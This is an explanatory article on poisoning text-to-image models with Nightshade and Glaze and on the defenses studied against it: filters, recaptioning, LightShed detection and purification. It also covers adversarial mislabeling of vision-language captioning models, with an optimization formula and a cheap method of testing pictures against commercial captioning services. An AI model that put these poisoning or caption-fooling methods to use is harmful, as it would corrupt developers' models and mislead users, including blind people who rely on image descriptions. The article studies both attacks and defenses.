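Shan and colleagues tested several filters on 300 poisoned samples per concept. They assumed that the developer knows how Nightshade works and has the model the attacker used to make the poison. In the table, recall is the share of poisoned samples that a filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. Each filter flagged 10% of the clean samples.

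| Filter | Poison | Recall | Precision | Drop in attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low image-text similarity | False captions | 89% | 91% | Not reported |
| Low image-text similarity | Nightshade | 47% | 63% | Less than 4% |
| High training loss | Nightshade | 47% | 73% | Less than 5% |
| Unusual gradients | Nightshade | Under 32% | Not reported | Not reported |

The similarity filter easily finds a cat picture with a caption about a dog. A Nightshade picture looks like a dog and has a dog caption, and only the generator's image encoder places it near cats. Shan and colleagues suggest that the filter misses the change because its encoder learned to match pictures with text, while the generator's learned to reconstruct pictures and so depends more on fine detail. The filter still did nearly five times better than chance, so Nightshade's changes are somewhat detectable.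 A filter designed for them might do better, but the researchers did not build one.

Catching 47% of the poison achieves little because 159 of the 300 samples remain, and Nightshade can succeed 70% to 80% of the time with only 50. A filter would have to catch five out of every six samples to leave 50.

The precision figures would also be far lower in practice. If a share $\pi$ of the data is poisoned, a filter with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$ has a precision of

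$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

About 37% of the samples used to test the high-loss filter were poisoned, judging by the reported figures. With 300 poisoned pairs among 100,000 clean ones, the same filter would flag 141 poisoned pairs and 10,000 clean ones, so 1.4% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned. A developer might accept losing a tenth of the clean pairs, since web pipelines already discard much more of their data than that. But Shan and colleagues warn that high-loss clean pairs are often the unusual examples a model most needs.

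Counting how often each concept appears doesn't expose the attack either. When the researchers drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30%. Adding 300 poisoned samples to the training data for the model they trained from scratch changed most concepts' frequencies by less than 30%.

### Why new captions don't remove Nightshade

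Many developers now replace web captions with ones written by a vision-language model. Wu and colleagues checked the documentation of 13 generators in their 2025 study of adversarial mislabeling. Three, including SDXL and FLUX, disclosed nothing about their captions. All the others since DALL-E 3 in 2023 used model-written captions, and only OpenAI and Google used captioning models that aren't public.

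Recaptioning corrects false captions, but Nightshade's captions are already accurate. When Shan and colleagues recaptioned every image with the BLIP model, the new captions often included the poisoned concept or something related, which recreated the poisoned pairs. The attack's success fell by less than 6%, both in training from scratch and on SDXL.

New captions would help only if the captioning model made the same error as the generator and described the altered dog as a cat. The generator would then train on cat-like features paired with a caption about a cat, so it would not learn a false association. A captioning model that used the generator's own image encoder might make this error, but Shan and colleagues did not test one.

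### Fooling the model that writes the captions

Recaptioning also gives attackers a new target. In adversarial mislabeling, the attacker alters a photograph of a statue so that the captioning model describes it as a cat. The generator then trains on a statue with a cat caption, the kind of false pair that recaptioning was supposed to remove. With $\phi$ as the captioning model's image encoder, $x_r$ as the statue photograph and $x_t$ as a cat photograph, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that solves

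$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\phi(x_r+\delta),\phi(x_t)\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\tfrac{16}{255}$$

Wu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the new caption mentioned the cat, did not mention the statue and matched the cat photograph better than the statue. Against three public captioning models (LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM), the attack succeeded 71% to 73% of the time on pictures from LAION-Aesthetic and 89% to 93% of the time on high-resolution photographs. The study's high success rates on generators, such as 99% on FLUX, came from training sets in which every poisoned picture had already succeeded against the captioning model. At a 73% success rate, an attacker who needs 125 such pictures would have to get about 171 into the dataset.

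A developer can defend against this by compressing or blurring each picture before captioning it, then training on the original picture with the new caption. The table shows the results for CogVLM and Stable Diffusion 2.1. The adapted attack accounts for JPEG compression when altering the picture.

| Change before captioning | Basic attack: pictures mislabeled | Basic attack: success on generator | Adapted attack: pictures mislabeled | Adapted attack: success on generator |
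|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 4% | 89% | 94% |
| Blurring | 11% | 9% | 42% | 76% |
| Random noise | 26% | 58% | 63% | 86% |

A clean generator scores about 9% on this measure, so compression and blurring stopped the basic attack completely. The adapted attack still worked after all three changes, although it was designed only for compression. It also raised the similarity between the picture and its false caption. A similarity filter that discarded 5% of clean pairs caught every picture from the basic attack but only 6% from the adapted one. The attacks' success rates may be higher than an attacker would usually get, because Wu and colleagues used the four pairs of concepts that had worked best without a defense.

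A stronger defense redraws every picture with a diffusion model before captioning. This cut mislabeling by the adapted attack to 1.7%, but it made the captions so much worse that a standard similarity filter would discard over a quarter of the dataset. Processing 50,000 pictures also took more than 26 days on one GPU, so 100 million would take about 140 years of GPU time.

Using three captioning models helped only if the developer chose among their captions largely at random. In that case, 38% of the altered pictures got a false caption, and the attack on the generator succeeded 60% of the time. When the developer always chose the caption most similar to the picture, 99% of the altered pictures got a false caption, because the attacker had optimized for that similarity.

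All these attackers had a copy of the captioning model. Without one, the basic attack worked less than 1% of the time. Wu and colleagues then designed the changes to fool eight public image encoders at once, and tested the pictures on captioning models they had not used to make them. The attack worked 81% of the time on BLIP-3, 73% on LLaVA and 19% on CogVLM. Google's captioning service mislabeled 45% of the pictures, and Microsoft's mislabeled 42%.

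An attacker can check pictures on such a service and publish only the ones that work. Finding 125 pictures that fool Google's service would cost about $2, based on the prices and the five queries per picture that Wu and colleagues report. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on successful pictures, the attack worked 73% of the time with Google's captions and 82% with Microsoft's. They reported the problem to both companies, and Microsoft replied that it had no security impact.

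The attack's low success rate against CogVLM suggests that a captioning model with an unusual image encoder is harder to fool without access to it. The tests predate the captioning models in 2026 pipelines, so they don't show how often the attack would fool those models.

### How LightShed finds and subtracts the changes

Anyone can download Nightshade, so a developer can make as many poisoned images as they need to train a detector. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) took this approach, and its detector identified 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones as poisoned.

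LightShed is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then produces a picture from the compressed version. Instead of reproducing the input, it learns to ignore what the picture shows and output only the pattern that a protection tool added. If $\hat\delta$ is this reconstructed pattern and $p_k$ is the share of its values equal to $k$, its entropy is

$$H(\hat\delta)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

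For a clean picture, the output should be almost blank and the entropy close to zero. If the entropy exceeds a threshold of about 0.07, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the pattern:

$$x_{\text{clean}}=x-\hat\delta$$

Detection alone may be enough for a developer with billions of pictures, who can discard the flagged ones. The rough estimate for poisoning "dragon" in a full web-scale dataset was 12,500 pictures, and at LightShed's detection rate only two or three of those would remain. Even with one false alarm per 10,000 clean pictures, the developer would lose only 100,000 out of a billion.

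LightShed works because Nightshade's changes follow regular patterns. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) studied these patterns in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*. They applied Nightshade and Glaze, separately and together, to nine pictures and examined how LightShed responded. They also measured the changes in a set of 42 pictures without using LightShed.

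The tools' changes followed the edges, shading and shapes already in each picture. Splitting the pictures into wave patterns of different sizes and directions showed that the tools had mostly altered the directions that were already strong. This helps hide the changes from people, but it also makes them predictable enough for a network to learn. LightShed's middle layers responded most strongly, and much of the response came from a few features.

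The paper lists detection rates of 93.8% for Nightshade, 50% for Glaze and 100% for Nightshade followed by Glaze. These rates come from an experiment that cut each tool's noise into different shapes and applied it at different strengths, so they don't contradict LightShed's original result. The 288 combinations work out to 48 for each kind of noise, so LightShed detected 45 of the Nightshade variants and 24 of the Glaze variants. The 100% rate suggests that using both tools may make a picture easier to detect.

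LightShed never detected one kind of coarse random noise in this experiment, probably because the noise was unlike anything in LightShed's training data. Martin and colleagues did not test whether this noise also poisons a generator, which it must do to be useful. In a 2026 follow-up, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma designed a less regular pattern that varied from picture to picture. LightShed detected it less often than Nightshade's noise but more often than Glaze's. They note that other kinds of detectors might respond differently.

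### Glaze has a different job

Many published attacks on artists' tools target Glaze, also from the University of Chicago. Glaze is meant to stop people from copying an artist's style by fine-tuning a generator on 10 or 20 of the artist's pictures. It makes a hidden version of the artwork in a different style, then alters the original so that an image encoder places it closer to the hidden version. Mist, a tool from another group, has the same purpose but interferes with the denoising process.

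Glaze is designed for fine-tuning sets in which most or all of the pictures carry its changes, whereas Nightshade has to work despite a large amount of clean data. Shan and colleagues needed 800 samples to poison a concept with Glaze's method, far more than with Nightshade and about as many as with ordinary false captions.

The two tools also fail in different ways. A developer training a general-purpose generator can discard any suspicious picture, but someone copying a particular artist needs that artist's pictures and so has to remove the protection. With only a few pictures to clean, that person can use a slow method.

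*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024) tested purification methods on style protections in a user study. One method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a picture and then uses a model to enlarge it and remove noise. According to Martin and colleagues, people sometimes couldn't reliably tell the cleaned pictures from the unprotected originals. Flat, smooth artwork was easier to clean than highly textured work. These results are evidence against relying on Glaze or Mist to protect a style, but the study didn't measure whether Nightshade's pictures can still change what a generator draws for "dog" after the same treatment.

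Removing protection has since become even simpler. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models, including FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3 and GPT-4o, with prompts such as "Denoise this image." In a user study on Mist, this worked better than LightShed, which needs examples of the protection for training. More capable models removed protections more effectively, and the researchers tried and failed to design protective changes that would survive this editing. Their eight case studies cover watermarks, deepfake protection, tracing and style protection, but not concept poisoning.

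Glaze's creators have disputed some of these attacks. IMPRESS, one of the earliest, searches for a picture close to the protected one that a diffusion model's autoencoder can reproduce accurately. Glaze's creators replied that IMPRESS works less well against carefully chosen protection settings and in realistic conditions.

### Should artists poison their pictures?

The idea for a more aggressive tool came partly from artists. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* describes a meeting at which the artist Karla Ortiz told Ben Zhao, who works on Glaze and Nightshade, that she would like prompts containing her name to produce bananas. Shan and colleagues report 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in its first five days. The two tools together had almost nine million downloads by June 2025, according to the University of Cambridge. Downloads don't measure how many people use the tools or how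 many altered pictures they have posted.

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a deterrent. Developers can ignore websites that ask crawlers to stay away and artists who join opt-out lists, and outsiders can't reliably check whether they do. If unlicensed pictures might damage a model, developers have a reason to respect such requests or pay for a license. Companies could also coordinate their poisoning. The researchers suggest that Disney might poison its pictures of Cinderella and agree with other companies on how to poison "mermaid."

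Each picture took an average of 94 seconds to make on the researchers' GPU, so 12,500 dragon pictures would take about two weeks on one machine.

Critics say the tools make artists feel safer than they are. In TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025), LightShed's developers say the tools give "only a false sense" of protection. They say they want to help artists get stronger tools, and they share LightShed's code only on request and for research.

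Shan and colleagues anticipated detection. They argue that a detector would have to process millions or billions of pictures, and that Nightshade still works as a "do not train" label if the developer discards every picture the detector flags. The first argument is weak because developers already run filters and captioning models over every picture. The second is stronger, but it fails if the developer uses LightShed to remove Nightshade's changes and then trains on the picture anyway.

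Another objection is that poison can harm people who did nothing wrong. If an attack succeeds, everyone who uses the affected word in a prompt gets bad pictures, including people who had no part in collecting the data. Poison could also harm developers who respect opt-outs, because someone may copy a poisoned picture to a site that allows crawling.

Some types of poison can also mislead blind people. Shan and colleagues say that false alt-text generally doesn't affect sighted visitors to a website, but screen readers read it aloud to blind visitors. Nightshade avoids this problem by keeping captions accurate. Pictures designed to fool captioning models could cause a similar problem by misleading software that describes images to blind users.

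### Has poisoning affected a generator in public use?

None of these studies documents an effect on a generator that the public uses. Shan, Wu and their colleagues trained or fine-tuned their own copies of models and knew how many poisoned pictures each training set contained. Shan and colleagues told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing, but they don't report finding its effects in any of those companies' products.

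An outsider would struggle to recognize such an effect. A generator can draw a dragon badly for many reasons, and a developer who noticed the fault during testing could revert to an earlier version of the model without telling anyone.
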